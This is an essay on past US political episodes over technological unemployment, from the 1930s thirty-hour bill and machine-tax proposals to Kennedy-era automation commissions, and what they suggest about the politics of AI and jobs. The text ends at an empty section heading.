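# What past US political episodes over automation predict about the politics of AI and jobs

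## What counts as a political episode over automation

Americans have long feared that machines will destroy jobs. In 1894, as Küsters and Schneider recount in *What is Technological Unemployment* (2025), Congress authorized the Department of Labor to study "the effect of the use of machinery upon labor". Since the late 1920s the fear has become an issue in national politics four times: around the Great Depression, in the decade after 1955, in the years before the 2020 presidential election, and since 2023 over artificial intelligence (AI). The first three times, the issue faded. How presidents, members of Congress, unions and voters acted in those episodes is some of the best evidence about how American politics will treat jobs lost to AI, but people who have studied that record draw quite different predictions from it.

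### The terms

Technological unemployment is joblessness caused by machines or methods that need less labor for the same output. The American economist Sumner Slichter probably coined the term, in a *New Republic* article of February 1928. He pointed to falling employment in factories and on railroads and concluded that the problem "will be with us permanently". The British economist John Maynard Keynes, who usually gets credit for the term, used it in 1930 to describe "a temporary phase of maladjustment", in which people find ways to save labor faster than they find new uses for it.

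Economists have never really settled what counts as technological unemployment. Küsters and Schneider collected all 153 articles in twelve leading economics journals that mention the term and found that most define it briefly or loosely. The writers largely agree that new technology can cause unemployment, though few believe it permanently reduces the demand for labor. Küsters and Schneider suspect that some of this agreement is a misunderstanding. If workers in one trade lose their jobs to a machine and find new ones a year later, one economist can call this technological unemployment, while another, looking only at the national unemployment rate, can take it as proof that there was none. They recommend stating each time how many people the claim covers (a person, an occupation or the whole economy) and for how long.

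Displacement is a narrower idea than technological unemployment. It means that particular workers lose particular jobs, whatever happens to total employment. A typesetter who loses a job to a machine and starts another the next morning has been displaced but not technologically unemployed. Automation is the replacement of human work by machines that control themselves. The word spread from the car industry in the late 1940s, and its meaning has always been less firm than that definition suggests.

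### Three questions that politics runs together

Political arguments about machines and jobs usually mix three questions: whether machines remove particular jobs, whether they raise total unemployment, and whether voters and politicians respond to either.

Few people dispute that machines remove particular jobs. In 1939 the economist Joseph Schumpeter gave the examples of coachmen who lost work to the automobile and bookkeepers who lost work to the calculator. He also counted cotton pickers who lost their jobs because other fibers had taken part of cotton's market. By that definition, workers can lose jobs to a technology that was never used in their workplace, which is one reason nobody has a clear count of such losses.

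It is harder to say whether total unemployment rises, because a machine that saves labor can also create demand for it. In Catalyst's *The Robot Revolution That Never Came*, Chris Tilly, a professor of urban planning at UCLA, describes how employers substitute machines for people, but cheaper production lowers prices, customers buy more, and firms need more people to make the extra goods. Suppose a shoe factory has 100 workers and a new machine halves the labor in each pair. If the price falls and customers buy twice as many pairs, the factory still needs all 100 workers. If they buy only a tenth more, it needs 55.

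The economist Hans Staehle set out the links in this chain in 1940: how fast the labor requirement falls, how far costs fall with it, how far prices follow costs, and how strongly buyers respond to prices. A monopolist breaks the third link by keeping the savings instead of lowering prices. Even then, the 45 shoemakers may find work elsewhere, perhaps in the firm that builds the machines, but that depends on the rest of the economy and on what other work they can do.

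Whether automation causes general unemployment or only displaces particular workers does not settle the politics. The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, set up by President Lyndon Johnson, made the best-known official attempt to separate the two in 1966. According to Akst's *Automation Anxiety*, the commissioners denied that technology was to blame for a great deal of unemployment but called it "a major factor in the displacement and temporary unemployment of particular workers". They summarized their view as "technology eliminates jobs, not work", which the blog Conversable Economist (2014) judged true of the 1960s but debatable since. A senator could accept all of these findings and still choose either to do nothing or to spend heavily on the displaced workers. Voters may fear job losses that economists think unlikely, or ignore losses that economists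 have measured.

### Two explanations of high unemployment

A second dispute throughout this history is over what causes high unemployment. The demand explanation is that total spending grows too slowly. The structural explanation is that unemployed people lack the skills for the available jobs or live too far from them.

In an imaginary country, all 1,000 workers have jobs. Over a year, better machinery lets each worker produce 3 percent more, but households, firms and government together buy only 1 percent more. Employers now need about 981 workers, so 19 lose their jobs, and there are no vacancies. Those 19 could do the same work as the other 981, and they would still have jobs if spending had grown by 3 percent. This is demand unemployment, and the remedy is a tax cut, public works or cheaper credit.

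Imagine a neighboring country that also has 1,000 workers, 19 of them jobless, and enough spending to support 1,000 jobs. The 19 vacancies are for laboratory technicians in the capital, but the jobless workers are loom operators in a mill town two hundred miles away. This is structural unemployment. A tax cut would mostly produce more advertisements for technicians, while the loom operators need training, help with moving, or an employer willing to come to them.

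Both countries have a jobless rate of 1.9 percent, so the rate alone cannot settle whether the demand or the structural explanation is right. Machines may have contributed to unemployment in both. But the two explanations call for very different policies and give different reasons to worry about machines. Someone who accepts the demand explanation can treat labor-saving machinery as harmless as long as the government keeps spending up, while on the structural view the machinery itself may be leaving people unable to find work. The 1966 commissioners leaned toward the demand explanation. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books remarked on their emphasis on government spending and tax policy as the means to full employment.

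### The four episodes

An episode is a period in which job loss to machines was a subject of national campaigns, hearings, commissions or bills. A burst of books about the threat to jobs or a strike in one industry counts only if national politicians take up the issue. A wave of layoffs does not count if nearly everyone in Washington attributes it to something other than machines.

| Years | What brought the subject forward | Where it ended |
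|---|---|---|
| 1928–1941 | Falling factory employment, then the Depression | War production pushed it aside |
| 1955–1966 | Automatic machinery in factories, computers in offices | A presidential commission reported in February 1966 |
| 2013–2020 | Forecasts that computers could soon do a large share of US jobs | It faded after the 2020 Democratic primaries |
| 2023 to the present | Generative AI | Still open |

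The starting dates are conventions, and some are imprecise. The phrase appeared in 1928, before mass unemployment. In 1955 a congressional subcommittee held hearings on automation. The third episode has an unusually clear starting point, a 2013 paper by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. It estimated that 47 percent of US employment was at risk of computerization within a decade or two. The estimate concerned what computers might become able to do, not how many jobs had been lost. The paper "turbo-charged" the debate, according to the LSE's review of *The Technology Trap*, Frey's later book. By the end of the decade Andrew Yang was seeking the Democratic presidential nomination on the claim, quoted in The National Interest's *The Technology Trap*, that automation of jobs was "the central challenge facing us today". A convenient opening date for the present episode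 is the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which The Nation describes as a fight to stop media companies from using AI to capture writers' creativity.

No episode occurred between 1966 and 2013, although automation continued. Robots took over more and more of the work in car assembly from the 1980s, and Tilly points to similar changes in steelmaking and coal mining. Between January 1990 and January 2010, the United States lost 6.3 million manufacturing jobs, 36 percent of the total. Yet automation was seldom the national issue from the 1970s to the 1990s, when factory towns were already in trouble. According to Akst, most people blamed the economic problems of the 1970s and 1980s on Japanese imports.

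Washington did respond in a way, but unintentionally. Vickers and Ziebarth (2019) point out in *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change* that Social Security Disability Insurance, which was meant for other purposes, became one of the most important responses to the decline of factory work. They also observe that people have often worried about machines when economic growth was slowing but technology seemed to be advancing quickly. That pattern fits the 1930s well but does less to explain the 1970s, when growth slowed and people worried about other things. The quiet decades therefore matter as much as the four episodes for predicting the politics of AI, because they show that large-scale displacement can happen without becoming a political issue under its own name.

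### What the historians argue

Historians set different boundaries for these episodes, mostly because they follow different people. *Chasing Automation* (Prout 2022) follows politicians, from President Warren Harding's 1921 conference to the Great Society programs of the mid-1960s. The reformers it covers never obtained the federal planning agency they wanted, but they left a lasting safety net of laws.

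Amy Sue Bix's *Inventing Ourselves Out of Jobs?* (2000) traces Americans' divided feelings about technology and progress to the Depression, when the crisis forced many of them to re-examine the idea that the two go together. Gregory Woirol's *The Technological Unemployment and Structural Unemployment Debates* (1996) identifies two periods when economists' usual optimism came under challenge, the late 1920s and 1930s, and the 1960s.

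Frey takes the longest view of the five and focuses more on harm to workers than on debate. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review's summary, *The Technology Trap* (2019) argues that labor-replacing technologies bring progress in the long run but often devastate much of the working population within their lifetimes. If that is right, the eventual recovery of total employment matters little to people who vote in the meantime.

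In *Labor's End*, the labor historian Jason Resnikoff (2022) departs from nearly all other writers on automation by treating it as an ideology, the belief that industrial progress must abolish manual labor. He argues that employers used this belief to hide that work was getting harder and unions were losing power.

### When "automation" meant something else

Resnikoff's case begins with the word "automation." TIME's *The Economy* traces it to a 1946 conference of Ford engineers, and in 1947 Delmar Harder, a Ford vice president, set up an Automation Department. According to RealClearBooks' *The Automation Myth* (2022), Harder's proposal relied mainly on nineteenth-century technologies for speeding up the production line. "All automation has meant to us is unemployment and overwork," one auto worker complained in the 1950s, as Resnikoff quotes in The Saturday Evening Post's *How Automation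 Made America Work Harder* (2022).

Job losses blamed on automation could also come from relocation. In an interview with Marta Checa, *Workers must challenge the narrative of tech progress*, Resnikoff describes a visitor to a Cleveland factory in the 1950s who would have seen machines doing most of the work, but not the jobs that the company had already moved to the South. Sometimes automation and relocation happened together. The American Planning Association's *Automation and Urban Planning*, written in the same period, describes an old plant abandoned in one community and a new automatic plant built in another. To the town that lost its plant, it made little difference whether automation or relocation had eliminated the jobs.

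Resnikoff's other main example is the office, where employers bought computers to shrink their clerical staffs. Clerical employment doubled from 4.5 million to 9 million between 1947 and 1956, but few offices had a computer before the mid-1950s, so that doubling mostly shows the growth employers hoped to stop. The continued rise in the number of clerical workers until the 1980s is better evidence that computers did not shrink these staffs. Many of these workers punched cards at speed for low pay.

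Tilly, who admires the book, thinks Resnikoff overreaches by implying that managers hardly ever thought about efficiency. By Tilly's calculation, the average factory worker produced over twice as much in 1974 as in 1947, after inflation, and by 1997 that figure had more than doubled again. Some of the gain came from speed-up and a changing mix of industries, but Tilly attributes most of it to better technology. That seems right, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim that "automation" was a loose label for new machines, faster lines and moved plants, and that employers often chose when to apply it. Blaming a machine for a lost job made retraining the worker seem the natural remedy, whereas the worker and the union might have bargained over a manager's decision to speed up the line or move the plant.

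Resnikoff makes the same argument about AI in *Contesting the Idea of Progress*, published in New Labor Forum, citing Amazon's checkout-free shops, where workers in India watched footage and drew up the bills by hand. He also predicts that employers will use chatbots to break up and cheapen skilled jobs far more than to replace the people in them. He based that forecast on the systems of 2023 and 2024, and later ones are far more capable, but his warning about labels does not depend on the forecast.

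### Five predictions

Five views of what the record implies for AI are in circulation, each leaning mainly on one stretch of the history:

- Only mass unemployment brings large reform, as in the 1930s, and anything short of it will bring little.
- Concern about machines fades when unemployment falls, as it did in the 1960s, and will fade again if the economy keeps creating jobs.
- Congress answers fears about automation with commissions and retraining programs, whatever the size of the problem.
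- Anger over lost jobs turns against trade and immigration, as it did between the 1970s and 2016, and machines escape most of the blame.
- AI will break the earlier pattern, because the technology, the workers it threatens or the speed of the change are different this time.

Some of these predictions can be true together. A Congress that appoints commissions in good times might still pass sweeping laws in a depression. But they conflict over whether automation can become a voting issue while unemployment is low, whom voters will blame, who will organize the affected workers, and which party will take up their cause.

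## The case that only mass unemployment brings large reform: 1928 to 1941

People who expect large reform only after mass unemployment can point to the years between 1927 and 1941. Officials first warned about machines when nearly everyone had work, and Congress did very little. By 1933 about a quarter of the labor force had no job, and over the next five years Congress set up work relief, unemployment insurance, a minimum wage and legal protection for unions. Few of those laws concerned machines, though, and nearly all the politicians who tried to restrain or tax machinery failed. The episode is therefore good evidence about how unemployment affects reform, but weaker evidence about how technology does.

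### Warnings while jobs were plentiful

In 1927, with unemployment at 3.9 percent, Labor Secretary James J. Davis, a former iron puddler, gave a speech on "The Problem of the Worker Displaced by Machinery", which Conversable Economist reprints at length. He described a bottle machine that let one worker do what 41 had done by hand, and a steel-rolling process with six times the capacity of the old one. He asked whether machinery was "giving us a permanent jobless class". But he also said that he was no alarmist, that "there must be no limits to that progress", and that the country needed a way of caring for workers until new jobs turned up, which he called "the new invention we need". He praised the recent restriction of immigration, without which he thought machines would have done far more harm.

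Davis had some reason to worry. The Temporary National Economic Committee, a joint inquiry by Congress and federal agencies into monopoly, later collected figures on four large industries. They appear in the Temporary National Economic Committee's *Final Report of the Executive Secretary* (1941). Dividing production by output per man-hour gives the hours of work that each industry needed:

| Change from 1923 to 1929 | Output per man-hour | Production | Hours of work needed |
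|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | +31.9% | +30.1% | −1% |
| Steam railroads | +18.2% | +3.3% | −13% |
| Soft coal | +8.1% | −5.3% | −12% |
| Hard coal | −3.6% | −20.9% | −18% |

Factories produced nearly a third more goods with about the same amount of labor, while the railroads and soft coal mines lost about an eighth of their work. Hard coal lost the most, likely because customers were moving to oil and natural gas. Machines in the mines cannot have been the reason, because an hour of labor there produced less in 1929 than in 1923.

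Senator Robert Wagner of New York raised the subject in the Senate in 1928. He wanted better unemployment statistics, public employment offices and public works that the government could speed up in a slump, but none of these became law until the Depression had begun. Around 1930 William Green, president of the American Federation of Labor (AFL), gave a House committee a long list of machines that had displaced workers, recorded in the hearings on *Unemployment in the United States*. He said that each new light-bulb machine had put 992 people out of work and that 100 machines in the shoe industry did the work of 25,000 men.

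A member of the committee asked Green whether he would prohibit invention. "Certainly not; no," he answered. He said labor wanted a share in the gains, and help from government and society for the people who lost their jobs. Another member, Emanuel Celler, suggested holding back new machines until the workers they would replace could find other jobs. Green replied that labor had not asked for that yet. Neither the labor secretary nor the country's leading trade unionist proposed any limit on machinery, even though both thought it was eliminating a great many jobs.

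### Technocracy and the thirty-hour week

The Depression gave such warnings a mass audience. In the winter of 1932–33 newspapers and magazines were full of Technocracy, a movement around the engineer Howard Scott, who held that machines had made the price system obsolete and that engineers should run the economy. *Economic Aspects of Mechanical Progress*, published in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine in March 1933, recalls some of the movement's fanciful claims, including a razor blade that would outlast its owner and a rayon factory that one man would run from a switchboard. It also gives the more sober example of seven men casting as much pig iron as 60 had before, the same figure Green had given Congress. People seem to have kept repeating a fairly small number of striking examples, which showed how far machines had changed particular jobs but not how much of the unemployment came from machines.

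The measure that came closest to becoming law was a bill by Senator Hugo Black of Alabama to bar from interstate commerce any goods from a workplace where people worked more than five days a week or six hours a day. According to Sagert's *Thirty-Hour Week*, the AFL had drafted the bill, and Black hoped it would create 6 million jobs. The Senate passed it 53 to 30 on April 6, 1933, and refused on April 17 to reconsider (Poverty Bay Herald, *Five-Day Week Bill*, 1933).

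The bill was appealing because it would spread the same work among more people. A factory with 100 people on 48 hours a week uses 4,800 hours of labor, and at 30 hours a week it would need 160 people. The difficulty was pay, because the bill limited hours and left wages alone. If the hourly wage stays the same, the original 100 workers lose more than a third of their weekly income to the 60 new ones, and total spending doesn't rise. If the employer keeps weekly pay the same, an hour of labor costs 60 percent more, and labor-saving machines become a much better buy.

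Whether Black's bill was a measure against machines is a matter of interpretation. Frances Perkins, Roosevelt's labor secretary, recalled in an oral history held by Columbia University that she had seen it as one of many attempts to apply the Technocrats' theories. She was speaking long after the events, and she had opposed the bill. Angry Bear's *What is the Most Useful Idea in Economics?* reprints Senate testimony, given with Black present, in which the economist Arthur Dahlberg disagreed with people who blamed advanced machines for technological unemployment. He blamed the practice of bringing in machinery while keeping long hours. By that reasoning, Congress could leave the machines alone and shorten the week, as Black proposed.

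According to the encyclopedia entry *Black Thirty-Hour Bill*, Roosevelt thought the bill was too rigid about hours and would not bring recovery, and he called it a "one paragraph bill." Perkins visited Black but failed to talk him out of it, because Black believed the president was on his side. In her account, preserved by Columbia University, Black eased off only when the administration offered the National Recovery Administration (NRA), under which each industry would agree on its own code of hours. Perkins said she also had a bill on wages and hours "up my sleeve" in case the NRA failed.

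Congress passed the National Industrial Recovery Act that June. The House approved it by 325 to 76, but some senators still preferred Black's thirty-hour bill, according to VCU Libraries' *National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933*. Wagner sponsored the act in the Senate, where the vote was much closer, 46 to 39, according to EBSCO. Black's bill had pushed the administration into producing this broader law of its own.

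Black's supporters revived his bill, which reached the Senate in March 1935 with a dissent printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Thirty-Hour Work Week* (1935). In August the Senate refused by 61 votes to 23 to substitute it for another labor bill, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. Some senators who favored shorter hours may have voted no to protect the other bill. Still, support had fallen from 53 votes in 1933 to 23, while unemployment remained at around a fifth of the labor force.

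### The codes, and the laws that lasted

The NRA codes came closer than anything else in this period to a federal restraint on machinery. The cotton textile code, the first, limited mills to running their productive machinery for two forty-hour shifts a week, and some other codes made firms get permission before adding capacity. The shift limit might spread work a little, but its more obvious purpose was to stop a glut of cloth and protect mill owners from rivals with newer equipment who could run day and night. The Temporary National Economic Committee's economists later discussed the codes in a chapter on trade associations and cartels, which seems the right category. The limits lapsed in May 1935, when the Supreme Court struck down the Recovery Act.

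The laws that survived dealt with joblessness and low pay whatever their cause. The Social Security Act of 1935 created unemployment insurance and old-age pensions, and the National Labor Relations Act of the same year, also Wagner's, protected union organizing. During the House hearings on social security (transcript kept by the Social Security Administration), Representative Roy Woodruff brought in an economist to discuss the thirty-hour week. Representative Fred Vinson objected that it was "no part of this bill". Woodruff, who had firmly supported the shorter week, told his colleagues he was beginning to doubt his own reasoning. When Congress finally regulated hours nationally, in the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, it left out the thirty-hour limit.

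General laws had a practical advantage because Congress could insure a glass blower against unemployment without deciding whether a bottle machine, a bank failure or weak demand for bottles had eliminated the job. A measure against machines required agreement on which machines were to blame, and its sponsors had to answer the charge that they opposed progress. This advantage probably explains much of the difference in outcome, though the general laws also had far larger constituencies.

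### 1940: the president, the committee and the tax

The new laws did not end unemployment, and a sharp recession in 1938 revived the debate over machines and jobs. In *Technology and Livelihood*, a study for the Russell Sage Foundation, Mary Fledderus and Mary van Kleeck noted that people heard the phrase "technological unemployment" more and more often in those years, and that the recession made many households feel less secure.

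In January 1940, Roosevelt (1940) said in his *Annual Message to the Congress* that production was back to its 1929 level, but that the country still had no jobs for "the surplus of our labor" that efficient industry had created. He described the task as "finding jobs faster than invention can take them away". Karl Compton, the president of MIT, publicly disputed the statement, according to Pessimists Archive. Although Roosevelt blamed efficiency for the surplus of workers, his remedy was a larger national income, "the only way we can be sure will take up the slack", which is what someone who held the demand explanation would have prescribed.

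The Temporary National Economic Committee held wide-ranging hearings on technology that spring. The committee's economists found that output per man-hour had kept rising between 1929 and 1939, though production was lower in 1939 than in 1929, so industry needed far fewer hours of work. They regarded technology as largely neutral and blamed the economic system that controlled it. Because their subject was monopoly, they mainly asked whether firms passed lower costs on to customers through lower prices.

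The committee's chairman, Senator Joseph O'Mahoney of Wyoming, went further and sponsored a "labor differential tax". The idea grew out of a loosely organized movement to tax labor-saving machinery, which began during the Depression with conversations among friends and letters to local newspapers and ended in federal proposals (Woirol 2018, *The Machine Taxers*). Professional economists did not support it.

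O'Mahoney's tax would have applied to a firm's gross income minus wages and materials, according to *Men and Machines* (1940), in which the New Zealand newspaper Wairarapa Times-Age summarized an American editorial. Suppose two firms each take in $1,000,000 and spend $400,000 on materials. One pays $500,000 in wages and would owe tax on the remaining $100,000. The other uses machines, pays only $200,000 in wages and would owe tax on $400,000. At a made-up rate of 5 percent, the first firm would pay $5,000 and the second $20,000.

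The Washington columnist William Bruckart ridiculed the bill in *Bruckart's Washington Digest*. He asked who could decide which machines saved labor, and joked that he might have to pay tax on his typewriter. Under the formula as the newspaper summary gives it, nobody would have to decide that, because a tax collector would need only the firm's accounts. The formula's weakness was that what remains after wages and materials includes profit, rent and interest as well as the return on machines, so a firm with high profits and hardly any machinery would also have paid heavily.

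Senator George Norris of Nebraska, a progressive who might have been an ally, objected in debate that the tax would leave people little reason to invent anything. He thought the country should hesitate a long time before putting up such a stop sign. O'Mahoney defended the tax as a stimulus to private employers, arguing that government had shown it could not provide enough jobs. Bruckart saw no chance that Congress would enact it, and Congress did not. One part of the case for the tax had some merit, because since the mid-1930s employers had paid payroll taxes on the people they hired and nothing comparable on the machines they bought. Even the hostile editorial suggested that Congress reexamine whether payroll taxes discouraged hiring.

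### How the war ended the episode

Roosevelt told Congress in the same January message that America refused "the European solution" of putting the unemployed to work on excessive armaments. But defense was the only item in that year's budget with an important increase. By June the Senate was considering a tax bill to pay for "national preparedness", a phrase from the title page of the Senate Finance Committee's hearings, *Revenue Act of 1940* (1940). James J. Davis, who had raised the alarm about machines thirteen years earlier, was by then a senator from Pennsylvania and a member of the committee.

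Arms orders raised spending quickly, and the armed forces then took millions of people out of the civilian labor market. By the usual estimates, unemployment fell from about 15 percent in 1940 to under 2 percent in 1943. Employers who had been accused of needing too few workers now faced a labor shortage, and the government wanted all the labor-saving machinery it could get. *Government Use of the Machine in War*, an address from November 1941, complained that federal offices had been slow even to adopt the typewriter and urged that "Government should organize to exploit the machine."

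Other things had already weakened the movement for a machine tax. Woirol attributes its failure to the rise of Keynesian economics, persistent accusations of hostility to progress, and the vagueness of most of the proposals. According to an Econlib post on Bix's history, the theory of aggregate demand likewise crowded out economists' interest in the subject. But ideas do not explain the timing very well. In January 1940 the president was still blaming industrial efficiency, and within two years hardly any national politician was. The war best explains how quickly the subject disappeared.

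### Hall's two-point threshold

The political economist Andrew Hall applies a version of this view to AI in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (Free Systems, May 2026). He distinguishes anxiety from backlash, by which he means concrete demands for punitive policies. He predicts that backlash will begin only when unemployment has risen by at least two percentage points and there is "a clear narrative that AI is to blame".

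Recent election research suggests that the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each one-point rise in unemployment. By that estimate, the Republicans would lose about two points if unemployment rose by two points before the 2028 election, which Hall notes would have been enough to turn Donald Trump's 2024 victory into a defeat. Trump won the popular vote by about a point and a half, so he would have lost it by about two and a half if two points of the electorate had switched to his opponent. Hall expects that a rise of five or six points, as in the Great Recession, would bring the party a crushing defeat in 2028. If unemployment reached the 10 to 20 percent that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned of, Hall thinks a realignment like that of the New Deal would be conceivable.

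Hall cites the economist George Stigler, who observed in 1973 that slumps move far more votes than the people they put out of work could account for. This may be why a change affecting two workers in a hundred could have such consequences. One explanation for the pattern, from Stephen Ansolabehere, Marc Meredith and Erik Snowberg, is that voters judge the national economy by what happens to people like themselves, so a layoff also affects the votes of neighbors and colleagues.

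Hall calls the threshold "obviously arbitrary" and says he is speculating. He also notes that the estimates come mostly from times when unemployment rose as the economy shrank, and that the link between the economy and votes has weakened as the parties have polarized. Two other problems seem at least as serious. A one-for-one relationship between unemployment and votes has no threshold. The figure is two points only because the 2024 election was close, and it would be higher in a lopsided year. The calculation also estimates when an incumbent party would lose an election, which is different from when voters would demand action against a technology.

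Unemployment rose by roughly 19 points between 1928 and 1932, and Herbert Hoover's share of the vote fell from 58 percent to just under 40. That is close to one point of vote share lost for each point of unemployment, although a single election in a collapsing economy cannot confirm the estimate. Machines were at most a side issue in the 1932 campaign. Voters removed Hoover, but his successor, Franklin Roosevelt, then helped block the thirty-hour bill.

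Hall himself attributes the New Deal to pressure from outside government, naming Senator Huey Long, the Townsend movement and the sit-down strikes. Long wanted to redistribute wealth, Francis Townsend's followers wanted generous old-age pensions, and the strikers wanted union recognition. None of these was mainly a campaign against machines. Hall adds that reform was possible partly because the financial elite had suffered along with everyone else. The AI companies, by contrast, forecast job losses in a growing economy, and he sees no modern American precedent for that.

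### Whether the Depression says anything about machines

The strongest objection to using this episode as a guide to AI is that technology did not cause the Depression. Most economists blame a collapse in spending, made worse by bank failures and a shrinking money supply. Machines that replace workers let a country make the same goods with fewer people, so they cannot explain why national output fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933. Vickers and Ziebarth recount that the economist Alvin Hansen drew the opposite lesson from the slump, fearing in 1938 that growth was over because innovation had run out.

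The objection is weaker for 1940 than for 1933. By 1940 production had recovered and millions were still out of work, as one would expect if industry had learned to do without them. But the labor force had also grown, and Roosevelt pointed out that hundreds of thousands of young people had come of working age each year. Output would have had to rise well above its 1929 level to employ everyone. It did reach that level during the war, which offers some support for the demand explanation, though the war is not a clean test because the draft removed so many workers at the same time.

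If the objection is right, the New Deal was a response to the Depression, and Congress might well have passed the same laws if nobody had mentioned machines. But mass unemployment did not guarantee large reform. Unemployment rose by far more than two percentage points in the severe slump of 1920–21, and the federal government's main responses were a conference and limits on immigration.

The years from 1938 to 1940 are the closest historical match to Hall's two conditions. Unemployment rose by more than four points in the recession, and soon afterward the president told Congress that industrial efficiency had created a surplus of workers. Not everyone blamed efficiency, and the war ended the debate early. Still, Congress passed a general law on wages and hours in the recession year, while O'Mahoney's proposed tax on firms that used less labor never became law.

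## The case that concern fades when unemployment falls: 1955 to 1966

In the second episode, unemployment peaked at 7.1 percent in 1961, less than a third of the 1933 figure, yet automation became a theme of a winning presidential campaign and Congress created a national commission to study it. By the time the commission reported in February 1966, unemployment had fallen to about 4 percent and the public argument was nearly over. People who expect worry about AI to fade as earlier worries did usually have these years in mind.

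### From hearings to the campaign

Warnings about automation came well before politicians took them up. In 1946 a *Fortune* cover story predicted that the factory worker would soon be obsolete, according to the history site Bunk. In 1950 the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener compared the automatic machine to slave labor and forecast unemployment that would make the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke" (quoted in The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis*, 2020). Unemployment then fell to 2.9 percent in 1953, and Congress did not take up the subject.

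In October 1955 Representative Wright Patman, a Texas Democrat, held nine days of hearings on automation before the Subcommittee on Economic Stabilization, a joint House and Senate panel. *Lessons From 1955* (Frazier 2025) describes witnesses marveling at computers that could process insurance claims and machines that needed little oversight. The members mainly recommended keeping up "a good, healthy, dynamic, and prospering economy" so that displaced workers could find other jobs. They also wanted better labor statistics, more retraining, and employers who would bear the "human costs of displacement and retraining". They urged unions not to mount "a blind defense of the status quo". Unemployment was then a little over 4 percent, and Congress passed no law on automation.

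Concern about automation grew after two recessions in which unemployment rose and then failed to return to its earlier low. Its low points were 2.9 percent in 1953, 4.3 percent in 1957 and about 5 percent in 1959. Because the recoveries had not brought the rate back down to its earlier level, many people looked for a more permanent cause than recession and blamed the new machinery. The next recession began in April 1960 and ended in February 1961, the month TIME published "The Automation Jobless", which Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014) reprints in part. There were 5.4 million people out of work, and TIME conceded that nobody had separated the jobs lost to automation from those lost to the general fall in business.

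In June 1960, a month after winning the West Virginia primary, John F. Kennedy told a union convention in Grand Rapids, Michigan, that he had seen West Virginia coal miners, "displaced by machines", who could not feed their children. He put the threat at "thousands of jobs" (*Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy at the AFL-CIO Convention*, 1960). The advance text of his Labor Day speech in Flint, *Excerpts of an Address Delivered by Senator John F. Kennedy* (1960), referred to "millions of Americans" facing technological unemployment.

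The remedies barely changed between the two speeches. Kennedy wanted a national conference of industry and unions, bargaining over new machines, technical advice for companies, a stronger federal employment service, more retraining, and unemployment benefits for people in training. His seventh point was faster economic growth, without which, he said in Grand Rapids, the other six "will not be able to halt increasing unemployment and distress". He blamed the slow growth on the previous eight years of policy, under a Republican president. Automation gave Kennedy a vivid way to attack a sluggish economy without asking anyone to give up machines.

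As president, Kennedy still warned about automation and still proposed the same remedy. In January 1962 his advisory committee of business, labor and public members gave him a report on automation. *Statement by the President on Receiving Report on Automation* (1962) summarizes its ten recommendations, which began with economic growth, included possible tax cuts, and put shorter working hours last. At a news conference a month later, a reporter cited a Labor Department estimate that machines replaced about 1.8 million jobholders a year. Kennedy answered that the country had to find 25,000 new jobs a week for ten years, for both displaced workers and newcomers. He called keeping full employment while automation replaced workers "the major domestic challenge, really, of the sixties", according to *The President's News Conference* (1962). He added that a growing economy could absorb the 1.8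 million, though industries such as coal and steel might keep some structural unemployment.

Twenty-five thousand jobs a week is 1.3 million a year, too few for 1.8 million displaced workers, let alone new entrants to the workforce. The 1.8 million was probably not a count of people who had lost their jobs. About 66 million Americans were employed, and output per hour was rising by about 2.8 percent a year. Multiplying the two gives roughly 1.8 million, which is how many fewer workers the country would have needed if output had not grown. Because output did grow, far fewer people lost their jobs. Commentators still quote Kennedy's remark, usually without his point about absorption.

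### How Congress came to create a commission

The idea of a commission came from the Senate. In July 1963 Jacob Javits, a New York Republican, introduced a resolution, with co-sponsors from both parties, for a presidential commission to study how fast technology was changing, which workers it was likely to displace, and how displacement related to overall unemployment. In November Philip Hart of Michigan, with Hubert Humphrey and Joseph Clark, proposed a commission that would instead look for ways to use new technology, especially from government research, to meet "unmet community and human needs". Humphrey introduced another bill in January 1964. The texts of the Javits and Hart proposals are in the hearing record of the Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964).

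President Lyndon Johnson sent Congress his own draft bill on March 9, and Hart introduced it the next day. In *Letter to the President of the Senate*, Johnson (1964) wrote that the technological revolution had given Americans the world's highest standard of living, but also "the spectre of poverty in the midst of plenty". Clark's subcommittee had already heard 26 witnesses on the earlier proposals when it questioned the secretaries of labor and commerce in July. Clark hoped the commission would also consider how disarmament might affect employment.

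Johnson signed Public Law 88-444 on August 19, 1964. Congress had combined Javits's questions about displaced workers with Hart's about community needs, and it gave the commissioners about a year to look ten years ahead. The 14 members included the union presidents Walter Reuther, Joseph Beirne and Albert Hayes, the economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell, the civil rights leader Whitney Young and several company heads. Thomas Watson, who ran IBM, joined in July 1965 after another member died. He took no part in recommendations about computers because IBM made them.

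*The Triple Revolution*, the most famous document of the episode, had little to do with any of this. About 35 writers, academics and activists sent the memorandum to Johnson on March 22, two weeks after his letter. The signers included the economist Gunnar Myrdal, the chemist Linus Pauling and the socialist Michael Harrington. Most of the memorandum was about "cybernation", their word for joining computers to automatic machines. The other two revolutions were in weaponry and human rights. More than 500 newspapers and magazines discussed the memorandum over the following year, according to *To get the whole world out of bed*, a critical response from the period in Modern Age.

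Productivity had grown by more than 3.5 percent a year for three years, and unemployment was still high. The signers concluded that machines were displacing people for good, and they told Johnson that even faster gains "can be expected from now on". They reasoned that the economy could soon produce more than enough with fewer and fewer workers, and that a system that paid people only for working would leave many of them with nothing to spend. To distribute this abundance, they proposed a guaranteed income for everyone, whether or not they had a job. They wanted "public measures that move radically beyond any steps now proposed or contemplated", a phrase that Free Systems' *The Cybernation Revolution* highlights. Johnson's commission, by contrast, was supposed to find out whether productivity growth and high unemployment were connected at all.

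### Structure or demand

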